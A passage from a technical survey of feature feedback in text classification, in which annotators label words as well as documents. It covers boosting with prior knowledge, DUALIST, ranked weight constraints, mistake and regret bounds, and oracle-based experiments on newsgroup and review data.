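An annotator who can write a whole rule can label every post with it. Schapire, Rochery and colleagues (2002), in *Incorporating Prior Knowledge into Boosting*, developed a method for this, and Schapire (2013), in *Advances in Boosting*, describes its use in a telephone help desk at AT&T. The company needed a classifier for callers' requests before it had any calls to train on. Boosting builds a classifier by adding up many simple ones, each of which here tested for a word or short phrase. An expert writes a rule p(x) that estimates the probability of a class for each example x, such as 0.9 for hockey when a post contains "puck". Training then minimizes

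Σᵢ ln(1 + e^(−yᵢf(xᵢ))) + η Σᵢ D(p(xᵢ) ‖ q(xᵢ))

In this formula, f is the classifier's score, y is +1 for hockey and −1 for baseball, q = 1/(1 + e^(−f)) is the predicted probability of hockey, D is the KL divergence, and η sets the influence of the rule.

Apart from a constant, the divergence for one post equals p ln(1 + e^(−f)) + (1 − p) ln(1 + e^f). This is the ordinary training loss for two copies of the post, one labeled hockey with weight p and one labeled baseball with weight 1 − p. The rule adds two weighted copies of every training post, so a patent by Di Fabrizio, Gupta and colleagues, *Spoken language understanding that incorporates prior knowledge into boosting*, describes a training set three times the original size. *Boosting with prior knowledge for call classification* (2005) reports that such rules could substantially improve classification on four data sets.

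A GE criterion applies to an average, but the rule applies to each post separately, so it pulls even a baseball post that mentions a puck toward a 0.9 probability of hockey. More data doesn't fully remove the effect of a bad rule, because both sums run over the same posts and grow together. If η is 1 and every labeled post with "puck" turns out to be about baseball, the best prediction for such posts is still a 0.45 probability of hockey. Schapire presents this as intentional, since the data should adjust the expert's judgment without entirely overwhelming it. Whoever runs the system can lower η as labels accumulate.

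### Imagined occurrences of a word

Settles (2011), in *Closing the Loop*, built an annotation program called DUALIST, in which people label words and documents on the same screen. Its classifier has to retrain between rounds without keeping the person waiting, so Settles chose naive Bayes. This model estimates the probability of each word in each class and multiplies these probabilities together for all the words in a post, as if the words were independent. It usually starts every count at 1, so that a word which has not yet appeared in a class doesn't get a probability of zero. DUALIST starts a labeled word at 1 + α in its class, with α set to 50:

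P(puck | hockey) = (1 + 50 + occurrences of "puck" in hockey posts) / (the total of such counts over the vocabulary)

Labeling "puck" with hockey thus has the same effect as seeing it 50 more times in hockey posts. Suppose the vocabulary has 10,000 words and the annotator has labeled ten words for each sport and no posts. The word counts for each class total 10,500, so "puck" has a probability of 51/10,500 in hockey and 1/10,500 in baseball. Each occurrence of "puck" in a post therefore multiplies the odds that the post is about hockey by 51.

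The method works best if the annotator labels about the same number of words for each class. With 20 hockey words and 10 baseball words, the totals are 11,000 and 10,500, so every unlabeled word becomes slightly less probable in hockey. The difference is under 5% per word, but it multiplies over a long post. In a post with one "puck" and 100 unlabeled words, the unlabeled words favor baseball by about 105 to 1 and "puck" favors hockey by only about 49 to 1, so the initial classifier would classify the post as baseball.

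DUALIST next makes one pass of EM. The initial classifier, based only on labeled words, assigns class probabilities to all the unlabeled posts. The program then counts words again, giving full weight to the posts the annotator labeled and a weight of 0.1 to the others. If "goalie" occurs 400 times in posts that the initial classifier assigns to hockey and 20 times in posts it assigns to baseball, its counts rise from 1 and 1 to 41 and 3. The classifier then associates "goalie" with hockey, even though nobody labeled the word. Settles found that further passes rarely improved accuracy.

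In an experiment with ten oracle-chosen words per class and no labeled documents, this one pass raised accuracy from 50.1% to 70.7% on the 20 Newsgroups collection and from 90.5% to 96.9% on the baseball-versus-hockey task. On university web pages it made almost no difference (67.5% and 67.8%).

The imagined occurrences lose influence as real ones accumulate. Suppose the annotator wrongly labels "Tuesday" as a hockey word. If it later appears 200 times in the labeled posts of each class, the counts are 251 and 201, and the word multiplies the odds of hockey by only about 1.25. However, the unlabeled posts weaken this correction because the initial classifier dealt with them using the mistaken label.

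An earlier method for naive Bayes, pooling multinomials (Melville and colleagues, 2009), keeps the two kinds of evidence in separate models. One comes from labeled documents and the other from labeled words. According to Settles, the method averages the word probabilities of the two models, while Small and colleagues describe averaging their predictions for a document. Small and colleagues give the weight of each model as

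ln((1 − error) / error)

Cross-validation estimates each model's error rate by testing it on labeled documents held out from training. If the document model is wrong 20% of the time and the word model 40%, their weights are 1.39 and 0.41, so the labeled words get 23% of the total weight. A word model no better than guessing gets zero weight. DUALIST has no comparable check on the quality of the word labels, but pooling needs enough labeled documents to estimate the two error rates.

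### Putting the weights in order

The methods so far treat all labeled words alike. Small and colleagues turn an expert's ranking of the words into constraints on the weights of a support vector machine. For their ranking of film-review words, from "terrific" down to "terrible", the constraints are

w(terrific) − w(lively) ≥ ρ₁
w(lively) − w(muddy) ≥ ρ₂
w(muddy) − w(terrible) ≥ ρ₃

Training chooses the gaps ρ together with the weights, by minimizing

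½ Σⱼ wⱼ² + C₁ Σᵢ ξᵢ − C₂ (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + ρ₃)

Here ξᵢ is the amount by which labeled review i falls short of its required score, and C₁ and C₂ are settings. The minus sign rewards wide gaps. The expert supplies only the order of the words, and the labeled reviews affect how far apart their weights end up. Another constraint keeps each of these weights within twice the largest positive and negative weights of an ordinary support vector machine, which limits how much the expert's opinion can affect any one word's weight.

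The published formula allows the gaps to be negative, so training on labeled reviews can override the expert's order. But the three gaps add up to w(terrific) − w(terrible), so swapping the weights of "lively" and "muddy" would not change the reward. Requiring each gap to be at least zero would enforce the order, but training on the reviews could then never reverse a mistaken ranking.

A second version avoids this problem by giving all the positive words one common scale. The expert also chooses a shape for the weights, such as equal steps or an exponential curve. With an exponential curve, the gap between ranks 1 and 2 might have to be at least 0.233ρ and the gap between ranks 2 and 3 at least 0.086ρ. Training can increase ρ only by widening every gap that limits it, so the middle-ranked words matter too. The expert has to do more than in the first version, judging roughly how the words'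 strength falls off as well as their order.

Small and colleagues tested the method on medical abstracts. A review of proton beam therapy had 4,748 abstracts, 243 of them relevant. For this review, a clinician supplied 70 positive terms in six ranks and 11 negative terms in three. Every version with weight constraints did better than an ordinary support vector machine, pooling multinomials and GE, including one that used only whether each term was positive or negative. The advantage was largest when there were few relevant abstracts to train on. GE was at a disadvantage because it did not use the labeled abstracts.

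### Classes, speed and mistaken labels

Settles compared GE with naive Bayes in the same experiment, using ten oracle-chosen words per class and no labeled documents. The table gives accuracy in percent and, in brackets, training time in seconds. Both naive Bayes methods include one pass of EM.

| Data set | Classes | GE | Pooling multinomials | DUALIST's classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 20 | 49.7 (326.6) | – | 70.7 (6.9) |
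| Reuters news | 10 | 82.8 (22.9) | – | 86.6 (0.3) |
| University web pages | 4 | 22.2 (4.9) | – | 67.8 (0.1) |
| Baseball or hockey | 2 | 49.9 (0.8) | 96.7 (0.1 or less) | 96.9 (0.1 or less) |
| Film reviews | 2 | 68.8 (1.8) | 73.4 (0.1) | 72.0 (0.1) |

Pooling and the method of Small and colleagues work only with two classes, which is why pooling has no results for the larger problems. Liu and colleagues' method and DUALIST handle any number of classes and let a word belong to several, so an annotator can label "score" with both baseball and hockey if the collection also covers other subjects. Raghavan and colleagues split a larger problem into two-class problems, one for each topic against the rest. The annotator then has to judge the words separately for each topic, since a word that identifies hockey may be irrelevant to motorcycles.

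The difference in speed matters most for interactive use, because an annotator can wait seven seconds between rounds but is unlikely to wait five minutes. The accuracy figures are less decisive. GE did no better than guessing on baseball against hockey, although naive Bayes reached nearly 97% accuracy with the same words, which suggests that GE's training failed on that problem. Settles also found that GE was often more accurate with more than 30 labeled words per class.

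DUALIST's accuracy was fairly stable for any α below 100, so the exact number of imagined occurrences seems unimportant. The choice of words matters more. On three of four data sets, increasing the number of labeled words from 10 to 100 improved accuracy much more than labeling 100 documents did, but on the Reuters news articles the extra words reduced accuracy. The oracle had to fill its quota with weak words, such as "south" for company acquisitions and "proven" for gold, and each of them received the same 50 occurrences as the best words. Settles doubted that people would offer such words. α could also be larger for "inning" than for "score", but Settles left that for later work.

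## What can be proved about feature feedback

Experiments on a few document collections cannot show how the benefit of feature feedback grows with the number of words, topics or classes. Several researchers have therefore proved bounds on how many labels a program needs, or how many mistakes it makes, when the annotator meets certain conditions. The bounds show what the annotator has to get right, but they don't measure time, so they can't show whether labeling words is a good use of the annotator's time.

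### Matching topics to classes

Poulis and Dasgupta started from the ambiguity of a highlighted word such as "filibuster", which may stand for a whole topic. In their model, each document is a mixture of T topics, and the program is given the mixture. Some topics each indicate one of k classes, while others are too general to indicate any. P is the set of topics that indicate a class, and |P| is their number. A document's label is the class indicated by one of its topics in P, drawn at random in proportion to the topics' shares. For example, a post might be 30% about goaltending, 10% about pitching and 60% about travel, which indicates neither sport. Its label is hockey with probability 0.75 and baseball with probability 0.25.

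The program has to work out which class, if any, each topic indicates. Poulis and Dasgupta proved that, from labels alone, finding an assignment of classes to topics that could have produced the observed labels is NP-complete, even with two classes. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-complete problem quickly, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

The proof translates 3SAT, an NP-complete problem, into documents. A 3SAT puzzle lists clauses such as "A or not-B or C", and the task is to choose true or false for each letter so that every clause holds. Poulis and Dasgupta create one topic for A and another for not-A. A document split evenly between these two topics appears twice, once labeled hockey and once labeled baseball, which is possible only if one topic indicates hockey and the other baseball. Each clause becomes a document split evenly among its three topics and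 labeled hockey, so at least one of the three must indicate hockey. If hockey stands for "true", any assignment of labels to topics that fits all the documents also solves the puzzle. A fast method for finding such an assignment would therefore solve 3SAT quickly. The documents are contrived, and the proof does not show that ordinary news articles are difficult.

Highlighted words make the search unnecessary. When the annotator labels a document and highlights a word, the program finds the topics that the word belongs to in that document and gives each topic one vote for the document's class. Once a topic has n₀ votes, the program assigns it the class with the most votes, provided that class has at least a fraction λ of them.

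This works under two conditions. When a highlight points to a topic, the document must have the topic's correct class with a probability of at least 2λ and any given wrong class with a probability of at most λ/2. The annotator must also not systematically avoid any topic in P. More exactly, the chance of pointing to a topic must be at least a constant c₀ times its share among the document's topics for the same class. A standard bound on how far random counts stray from their averages then shows that

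n₀ = (6/λ) ln(Tk/δ)

votes are enough to classify every topic that reaches n₀ correctly, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. (The published theorem has δ outside the logarithm, but the proof needs it inside.) If the topics in P are equally common, each of them reaches n₀ after an average of at most n₀|P|/c₀ documents. The number of documents therefore grows as |P| ln(Tk), and adding irrelevant topics hardly matters.

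The constants in the bound are large. With 200 topics, 20 classes, λ = 0.4 and δ = 0.05, n₀ is about 170. If 40 topics indicate a class and c₀ is 1, the bound is about 6,800 labeled documents. In their experiments, Poulis and Dasgupta set n₀ to 2 and used at most 500 labeled documents. The bound's rate of growth is useful, but its value is a poor guide to how many documents a real project needs.

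The condition on wrong classes allows a lot of careless highlighting, as long as the same wrong association does not keep recurring, but people do make recurring errors. In a small study by Poulis and Dasgupta, some of the five annotators confused for-sale notices with posts about cars or computer graphics, and the words they picked for the for-sale class predicted it less well than the words they did not pick. Poulis and Dasgupta expected more data and more annotators to reduce this effect, but more votes do not help if most annotators share the confusion.

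### A smaller complexity term for linear classifiers

For linear classifiers, Poulis and Dasgupta weaken the penalty on the weights of marked words, which has the same effect as increasing those words' counts. They also proved a bound on how such a classifier performs on new posts. With high probability,

loss on new posts ≤ loss on labeled posts + 2R + a small term that shrinks as labels accumulate

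R is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the classifiers under consideration could fit random labels. If they could fit almost anything, a good fit to the labeled posts is weak evidence. With n labeled posts,

R ≤ ‖w\*‖ × √(‖x_o‖²/c + ‖x_R‖²) × √(2/n)

Here w\* is the good classifier that training is meant to find, and ‖w\*‖² is the sum of its squared weights. The vector x_R contains a post's counts for the relevant words, those with a nonzero weight in w\*, and x_o contains its counts for all other words. The bound uses the post for which the middle term is largest. The constant c is how many times weaker the penalty is for marked words, so c = 1 means no feature feedback.

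Suppose the squared norms are 90 for the irrelevant part and 10 for the relevant part. Without feedback, the middle term is √100 = 10. With feedback and c = 9, it is √(90/9 + 10) = √20, or about 4.5. Because R also shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, training without feedback would need five times as many labeled posts to reach the same value. No choice of c can bring the middle term below √10.

The paper uses c in two opposite senses. The theorem multiplies the penalty on a marked word by 1/c, with c greater than 1, while the algorithm multiplies it by c, with c less than 1. The value of 1/20 in the experiments therefore corresponds to c = 20 in the theorem, which gives √14.5, or about 3.8, in the example.

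The theorem shows only that feedback lowers an upper bound on the loss. Ordinary training may do much better than its own upper bound, so proving that feedback reduces errors would also require a lower bound on the loss of ordinary training.

The theorem also assumes that the annotator marks exactly the relevant words. The same proof gives a figure for imperfect marks, because the quantity under the square root comes from a product:

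(Σⱼ Aⱼ(wⱼ\*)²) × (Σⱼ xⱼ²/Aⱼ)

Aⱼ is 1/c for a marked word and 1 for any other. If ‖w\*‖ is 1 and c is 9, perfect marks give (1/9) × (90 + 9 × 10) = 20, as before. If the annotator also marks irrelevant words that account for 30 of the 90 in squared counts, the product rises to about 47. Missing relevant words is worse in this example. If the annotator marks only half of the relevant words, which carry half of their squared weight and half of their squared counts, the product is about 78. If the annotator marks only irrelevant words, with a squared norm of 10, the product is 180, compared with 100 for no feedback.

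Someone who highlights words while reading may mark "puck" in one post and "goalie" in the next, so a complete list is hard for them to give. *Few-Shot Learning with Per-Sample Rich Supervision* (Visotsky, Atzmon and Chechik, 2019) extended the bound to marks that differ from example to example. If only 10 of 1,000 features matter in each example, the extended bound behaves as though there were 10 features in total, even when the 10 are different each time. The proof gives each pattern of marks its own copy of the feature list, fills the unused copies with zeros, and applies the earlier argument to the longer list.

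Pukdee, Sam and colleagues allow for annotator error in *Learning with Explanation Constraints* (2023). An annotator might state that the count of "puck" should affect the score more than the count of "Tuesday". The program then searches only the classifiers that satisfy such statements to within a tolerance. Their bound adds the error of the best remaining classifier to the complexity of the remaining set. Correct statements reduce the complexity without raising that error. A false statement can exclude every good classifier, and further labels will not restore them.

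Pukdee and colleagues calculated the gain for linear classifiers when examples are spread evenly over a sphere, an assumption that word counts don't meet. With many features, knowing the direction of the weights to within 30 degrees halves the complexity term, so a quarter as many labels give the same value. But if the best classifier is 40 degrees from the stated direction, the 30-degree limit excludes it. A 60-degree limit would include it but reduce the complexity term by only about 13%.

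### Learning from the difference between two examples

A different theory covers discriminative feature feedback, in which the annotator corrects a mistake by naming a feature that the new example has but the example shown by the program lacks. For instance, stripes distinguish zebras from horses, though not from all other animals.

In the model of Dasgupta and colleagues, the examples fall into m groups hidden from the program, and a class may contain several groups. The named feature must separate the two examples' whole groups.

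The program builds a list of rules, each attached to an example. Dasgupta and colleagues demonstrated this on 101 animals in seven classes. When the program misclassified an animal, a simulated annotator gave the correct class and a feature chosen at random from those that distinguished the animal from the rule's example. The first animal was a frog, so "amphibian" became the default answer. The program then called a worm an amphibian, and the annotator answered "other" and "no backbone". The program added the rule that animals without a backbone belong to "other", with the worm as its example. Later, it applied this rule to a termite, and the annotator answered "insect" and "six legs", so the program narrowed the rule to exclude animals with six legs. The program made 14 mistakes in total and ended with eight rules.

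The learner makes at most m² mistakes. Each mistake adds one feature to one rule, so the number of mistakes equals the total number of features in the rules. Because the annotator's features apply to whole groups, a rule always holds for the whole group of the example that started it. Later members of that group therefore match an existing rule and never start a second one, so there are at most m rules, one per group. After its first feature, a rule gains another only when a member of a different group wrongly matches it, and the new feature excludes that whole group. Each rule therefore has at most m features.

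The bound does not depend on the number of available features, which may be infinite. Dasgupta and Sabato later proved that no algorithm can guarantee a bound of lower order than m². In their construction, each pair of groups has two features that might separate it, and a mistake reveals which one does for only one of the m(m − 1)/2 pairs.

A decision tree with ten leaves has ten groups, because the question where the paths to any two leaves divide separates them. The program would therefore make at most 100 mistakes in learning it. Comparisons also make some rules computationally easier to learn. Rules of the form "(A and B) or (C and D)" are provably intractable to learn from labels alone in the standard setting. A variant of the algorithm makes at most 5 × (3 + 1) = 20 mistakes in learning a rule with five such terms of three conditions each.

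These guarantees depend on m being small, which depends on how general the annotator's answers are. Dasgupta and colleagues give the example of a seahorse that the program takes for a mammal because it resembles a horse. "Lives in water" is a good answer if the horse's group contains only land mammals. An annotator who sees just the two pictures might instead name a feature that happens to distinguish these two animals. For that answer to be valid, the groups have to be smaller, so there are more of them. In the extreme case, every example is its own group and the bound is useless.

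### What an annotator's errors cost

The bound of m² holds only when there are no errors. A program could treat each error as correct and add groups to accommodate it, but Dasgupta and Sabato showed that this can require many more groups. Suppose every example belongs to one class except for a single mislabeled example that has none of the available features. No two examples with exactly one feature each can share a group, because no single feature is true of both and false of the mislabeled one. The error therefore turns one group into at least D + 1, where D is the number of features. With the 33,378 features of the news collection described earlier, the square of the number of groups would exceed a billion.

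Dasgupta and Sabato instead let up to e answers be exceptions. Their program adds a feature to a rule only after the annotator has named it more than s times, where s is the largest number of exceptions that could share a feature. It also deletes any rule that becomes longer than a correct rule could be. The program makes at most

(m + e)((s + 1)(m − 1) + e + 2)

mistakes. Sabato (2022), in *Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback*, found that the waiting was unnecessary. The newer algorithm adds each feature immediately and deletes a rule once it has m features. An exception can start a bad rule or spoil a good one, but not both, so the program creates at most m + e rules. Sabato's bound is m(m − 1) + me. (This count omits the mistakes that lead to new rules, which add at most m + e.) With ten groups and five exceptions that may all share a feature, the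 older bound is 915 and the newer one is 140.

With m groups, each exception can still cause about m mistakes. If each group has its own class, a randomized algorithm by Sabato reduces this to six per exception, and the expected total for e exceptions is at most 2m(m − 1) + 6e. For ten groups, this is an improvement only when there are more than 22 exceptions.

If 2% of the examples in a random stream are exceptions and there are ten groups, the bound for Sabato's simple algorithm allows mistakes on 20% of the examples in the long run. Another algorithm brings the mistake rate down toward 2%, but it is not computationally efficient, and whether an efficient one exists is an open question.

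### The best possible number of mistakes

These results all assume groups separated by single features. Bar Oz and colleagues drop this assumption and start from a set of possible annotators. Each annotator is a complete list of answers, with a class for every example and a feature for every pair of examples in different classes. The program is given the set but not which annotator is answering.

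To find the best possible number of mistakes, Bar Oz and colleagues consider a game. In each round, an opponent presents an example, and the program answers with a class and an earlier example as its explanation. The opponent always declares the answer wrong and gives another class and a feature. All of the opponent's responses together must be consistent with at least one possible annotator. The discriminative feature feedback dimension, d, is the largest number of rounds for which the opponent can keep this up, whatever the program answers.

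The opponent can force any deterministic algorithm to make at least d mistakes. One algorithm guarantees at most d by choosing, in each round, the answer that would leave the smallest dimension after the worst possible correction. Bar Oz and colleagues prove that each mistake this algorithm makes lowers the dimension by at least one.

They also constructed a case in which d is 1 but the number of mistakes has no finite bound when learning from labels alone. In terms of posts, the vocabulary is infinite and a single word, unknown to the program, decides the class. The program starts with an empty post labeled baseball and a post containing every word, labeled hockey. It predicts baseball for each new post and displays the empty post as its explanation. At the first mistake, the annotator names the deciding word, such as "puck", and the program makes no more mistakes. With labels alone, an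 opponent can always present a post that contains half of the words still under consideration, then give whichever class the program did not predict. Infinitely many candidates remain each time, so the opponent can keep causing mistakes forever.

The contrast is less extreme for a finite vocabulary. Each mistake then eliminates half of the candidates, so with 33,378 words the opponent can force about 15 mistakes instead of one. The example also depends on a very helpful annotator, who in effect knows the rule and states it at the first opportunity. Every word in the new post distinguishes it from the empty post, but the annotator always names the one that decides the class.

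If the annotator errs in up to e rounds, a program can restart the optimal algorithm whenever it has made d + 1 mistakes since it last started. The algorithm makes at most d mistakes with a correct annotator, so the annotator must have erred at least once during each run that ends in a restart. The program therefore makes at most (e + 1)d + e mistakes. Bar Oz and colleagues proved that this bound is nearly the best possible in general. For every d of at least 2, they constructed a set of annotators with dimension at most d for which no algorithm, even a randomized one, can guarantee fewer than (e + 1)d − e − 2 mistakes on average.

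The construction uses secret sharing, a technique from cryptography. Two points determine a straight line, but one point leaves every slope possible. With a curve of higher degree, d points can determine a secret while d − 1 points give no information about it. The features that the annotator names for one displayed example act as such points, and points from different displayed examples can't be combined. If the program uses a mislabeled example as an explanation, the features it receives are worthless, but it can't detect this until it has made d mistakes.

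This rules out a general no-regret algorithm, meaning one whose regret per round approaches zero. Regret here is the number of mistakes beyond the annotator's own errors. With d = 3, 12,000 rounds and 999 annotator errors, the lower bound is 3,000 − 999 − 2 = 1,999 mistakes, a regret of 1,000, or one for every 12 rounds. Longer runs with proportionally more errors give the same rate. For learning from labels alone, no-regret algorithms exist for every problem with a finite dimension.

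The result concerns the worst set of annotators, whose features are uninformative until the last one arrives. An ordinary feature such as "puck" is informative immediately. Some sets of annotators allow no-regret learning, including any whose features add nothing to the labels. In the model with m groups, d is of order m², so the general bound would give on the order of m² mistakes per error, but Sabato's algorithm makes only about m. Bar Oz and colleagues leave open which properties of a problem determine the number of mistakes per error.

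### Recommending articles to a user who highlights words

In all the protocols above, the annotator supplies the correct class, but people often give only a rating, which does not show what a better answer would have been. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (2025) compares ratings with more informative comments on a sequence of choices. Finding a four-digit code from right-or-wrong ratings can take 10,000 attempts. If someone points out the first wrong digit each time, 37 attempts are enough, and if they also give the correct digit, five are enough. In the paper's general analysis, the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the length of the sequence when the feedback is only a rating, but not when it identifies the first mistake.

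*Linear Bandits with Feature Feedback* (Oswal, Bhargava and Nowak, 2019) studies ratings combined with highlighted words. In a linear bandit problem, a program repeatedly chooses an item and sees a noisy rating of it. The expected rating is a weighted sum of the item's features. There are T rounds and d features, k of which have nonzero weights. Regret here is the difference between the expected ratings of the best available item and the chosen item, summed over all rounds. Without feature feedback, the regret of standard algorithms grows as d√T, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

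Oswal and colleagues let the user highlight words that influenced the rating. Their program ignores every word until the user highlights it. In round t it recommends a random article with probability 1/√t, which amounts to about 200 random recommendations in 10,000 rounds. Otherwise it applies a standard bandit algorithm to the highlighted words. Its regret grows as

k√T + 1/p²

where p is a lower limit on the probability that the user highlights any given relevant word when shown a random article. Even a program that knew all the relevant words from the start would have a regret of order k√T.

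In the simulations by Oswal and colleagues, which had 40 features, 5 of them relevant, replacing d with k reduces the first term by a factor of 8. The version of 20 Newsgroups they used has 47,781 features, of which 30 to 100 were relevant to each topic, so the factor is roughly 480 to 1,600. The standard algorithm would also have to store a matrix with more than two billion entries, so they ran only their own algorithm on the full vocabulary.

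These factors overstate what the highlights contribute, because d√T is not the best possible result without them. A program without highlights can still exploit the fact that few features matter. *Sparsity-Agnostic Linear Bandits with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) cites a proof by Lattimore and Szepesvári that such a program cannot avoid regret of order √(kdT), even if it knows k. Compared with that limit, highlights reduce regret by a factor of √(d/k), which is about 22 to 40 for the newsgroups and less than 3 for the simulations. In the worst case, no program can eliminate this difference without highlights, but Oswal and colleagues note that regret of order k log(d)√T is possible without them when the features are favorably distributed.

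Highlighting irrelevant words does limited damage. If the user marks k′ of them, the first term becomes (k + k′)√T, so adding 50 irrelevant words to 50 relevant ones would double it. Rarely highlighted words can do much more damage. If a relevant word occurs in one of every 1,000 articles, p is at most 0.001 and 1/p² is at least a million. With 100 relevant words, k√T does not reach a million until round 100 million. The program needs about 1/p random recommendations to find the word, and because those recommendations become less frequent over time, finding it takes about 1/p² rounds.

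The proof assumes the worst possible recommendations during all of those rounds. Oswal and colleagues point out that this is pessimistic, because the program can already use the relevant words it has found. But if the user never highlights one of the relevant words, p is zero and the theorem guarantees nothing, however accurate the other highlights are.

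## Experiments with simulated annotators

Most measurements of how much labeled words improve a classifier come from simulations, because an oracle, unlike a person, can answer thousands of questions about words and then answer them again when an experiment restarts with different documents. Simulations also let researchers compare many ways of choosing the questions.

### How the oracle ranks words

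Raghavan and colleagues rank words by their information gain, computed from the hidden labels:

IG = Σ P(c, t) ln( P(c, t) / (P(c) P(t)) )

The sum runs over the two classes c and over t, which is 1 for documents that contain the word and 0 for the others. The words with the highest information gain are both distinctive and common. For example, in a collection of 1,000 hockey posts and 1,000 baseball posts, a word like "puck" that occurs in 200 hockey posts and no baseball posts has an information gain of 0.075. If "Zamboni" occurs in 10 hockey posts and no baseball posts, its information gain is only 0.0035. "Game" ranks above "Zamboni", with 0.005, if it occurs in 500 hockey posts and 400 baseball posts, even though it barely distinguishes the two sports.

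Raghavan and colleagues built an oracle that ranked the features using the labels of the whole collection, then kept however many of the top features gave the best results. This gives only an approximate upper bound on the benefit of feature feedback, although they treat it as an upper bound. The oracle scores each word separately, so two words that always occur together can both rank high even though the second adds nothing. A search over combinations of words might do somewhat better. Features chosen by people also occasionally do better than the oracle's. On the Hurricane Mitch problem, with seven labeled documents, F1 was 0.04 without feature feedback, 0.46 with the oracle's top 20 features and 0.60 with the features that human participants had marked as relevant. With 22 labeled documents, the oracle was ahead, at 0.63 against 0.58.

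### How many words to keep

Raghavan and colleagues' main experiment covered 42 problems. Forty of them set one category against the rest of its collection: ten Reuters news topics, 20 newsgroups and ten news events. The other two were baseball against hockey and cars against motorcycles. The program kept the oracle's top k features and deleted all others. It started with one random document from each class and chose further documents by uncertainty sampling. For the Reuters topics, k started at all 33,378 features and was halved repeatedly down to 32. The table gives F1 with all the features and with the best k, averaged over the problems in each group.

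| Problems | 7 documents, all features | 7 documents, best k | 22 documents, all features | 22 documents, best k | 1,000 documents, all features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters topics | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| News events | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| Baseball or hockey | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Cars or motorcycles | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.90 |

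For baseball and hockey, the best number of features to keep (k) was 25 with seven labeled documents and 200 with 22 documents. In 31 of the 42 problems, the best k with seven documents was no larger than with 22, and with 1,000 documents the full set of features gave better scores. Removing weak words helps when labels are few because the classifier otherwise spreads its weight over all the words. Once it has enough labels to learn the right weights, removing words discards useful evidence. For the Reuters topic "trade" and the news stories about basketball labor disputes, however, a large number of features mattered even with few labels.

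On all 42 problems, some smaller set beat the full one. This is partly because the best of about a dozen sizes will usually beat any particular size by chance. Chance is unlikely to explain a rise from 0.43 to 0.72, but it could explain some of the smaller gains.

Raghavan and colleagues also report efficiency, which measures how fast a method learns over the first 42 documents. They take the F1 of a classifier trained on 1,000 random documents as the target and measure how far each method falls short of it on average. If random sampling falls short by 0.4 and active learning by 0.1, the efficiency is 1 − 0.1/0.4, or 0.75. For cars and motorcycles, the published efficiency falls from 0.68 with all features to 0.32 with the best k. The best k cannot do worse than all features, because the full set is one of the candidates, so the two numbers are probably swapped. F1 on the same problem rises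 sharply with the best k, and in a later experiment that used the oracle's top 20 features, efficiency rose from 0.18 to 0.66.

Feature selection could help by giving the classifier better weights or by improving the choice of documents to label. To separate these effects, Raghavan and colleagues ran a version in which the program chose all its documents using the full vocabulary and deleted the weak features only at the end. The results were almost the same as when it deleted them at the start, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Most of the benefit therefore comes from a better model rather than a better choice of documents.

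### Who proposes the candidate words

An annotator can only judge the words that are proposed as candidates. In 2008, Druck and colleagues compared two ways of choosing candidates by running their GE method with each on nine data sets. In the first, the oracle supplied the words with the highest information gain. In the second, the words came from latent Dirichlet allocation, a topic model that groups words by how they occur together in unlabeled documents. The same oracle then labeled or discarded each candidate.

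They compared GE with entropy regularization, a method that trains on labeled documents and also favors confident predictions on unlabeled ones. For each data set they found the number of labeled documents at which this method was no longer distinguishable from GE in a statistical test. Assuming that a document takes five times as long to label as a word, the estimated speed-up is

5 × labeled documents / candidate words

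For baseball and hockey with the oracle's candidates, this is 5 × 200/50 = 20. The table gives the average number of words labeled, F1 and the speed-up for both sources of candidates.

| Data set | Candidates | Oracle's list: labeled | F1 | Speed-up | Topic model's list: labeled | F1 | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 50 | 43.7 | 0.797 | 15 | 4.6 | 0.623 | 2 |
| Real or model cars and aircraft | 100 | 97.5 | 0.651 | 8 | 29.5 | 0.559 | 4 |
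| University web pages | 100 | 88.8 | 0.774 | 3.5 | 17.5 | 0.615 | 1 |
| Medicine or space | 50 | 50 | 0.952 | 9 | 14.3 | 0.927 | 4 |
| IBM or Mac | 50 | 43.7 | 0.855 | 11 | 10.4 | 0.817 | 5 |
| Baseball or hockey | 50 | 50 | 0.954 | 20 | 10.8 | 0.915 | 4 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 500 | 494.4 | 0.704 | 6.5 | 269.6 | 0.667 | 3 |
| Finance or healthcare | 50 | 50 | 0.583 | 5 | 9.4 | 0.588 | 5 |
| Industry sectors | 175 | 163.9 | 0.730 | 4 | 50.7 | 0.596 | 1.7 |

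The estimates range from 3.5 to 20 with the oracle's list and from 1 to 5 with the topic model's. The lower range is the better guide to a new project because nobody can compute information gain without labels. The higher range depends on an expert who can list dozens of the most predictive words unprompted, and Liu and colleagues had found that unaided users think of only a few. The loss from using the topic model's list is greatest for film reviews, where the oracle accepted fewer than five of its 50 words. Topic models group words by subject, and a film's subject is a weak predictor of whether the reviewer liked it.

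Druck and colleagues consider the estimates conservative because a discarded word counts as much as a labeled one. But the factor of five comes from Raghavan and colleagues, and in the 2008 study's own tests with people, labeling words was only 3.7 times faster. Using that figure would reduce every estimate by about a quarter and make labeling words slower than labeling documents for the university web pages.

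Unlabeled words can contribute more when fewer words are labeled. For baseball and hockey, letting the oracle's 50 labeled words vote on each post gave an F1 of 0.925, a GE model that gave unlabeled words no weight reached 0.939, and full GE reached 0.954. With the topic model's list of about 11 words, voting fell to 0.779 and the restricted model to 0.853, but full GE still reached 0.915. Many posts contain few or none of the words on the shorter list, so the model depends on what it has learned about the rest of the vocabulary. For film reviews, however, the unlabeled words added slightly less with the short list than with the long one, and for finance and healthcare, plain voting with the oracle's words beat GE by 0.653 to 0.583.

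### Letting the model choose the words

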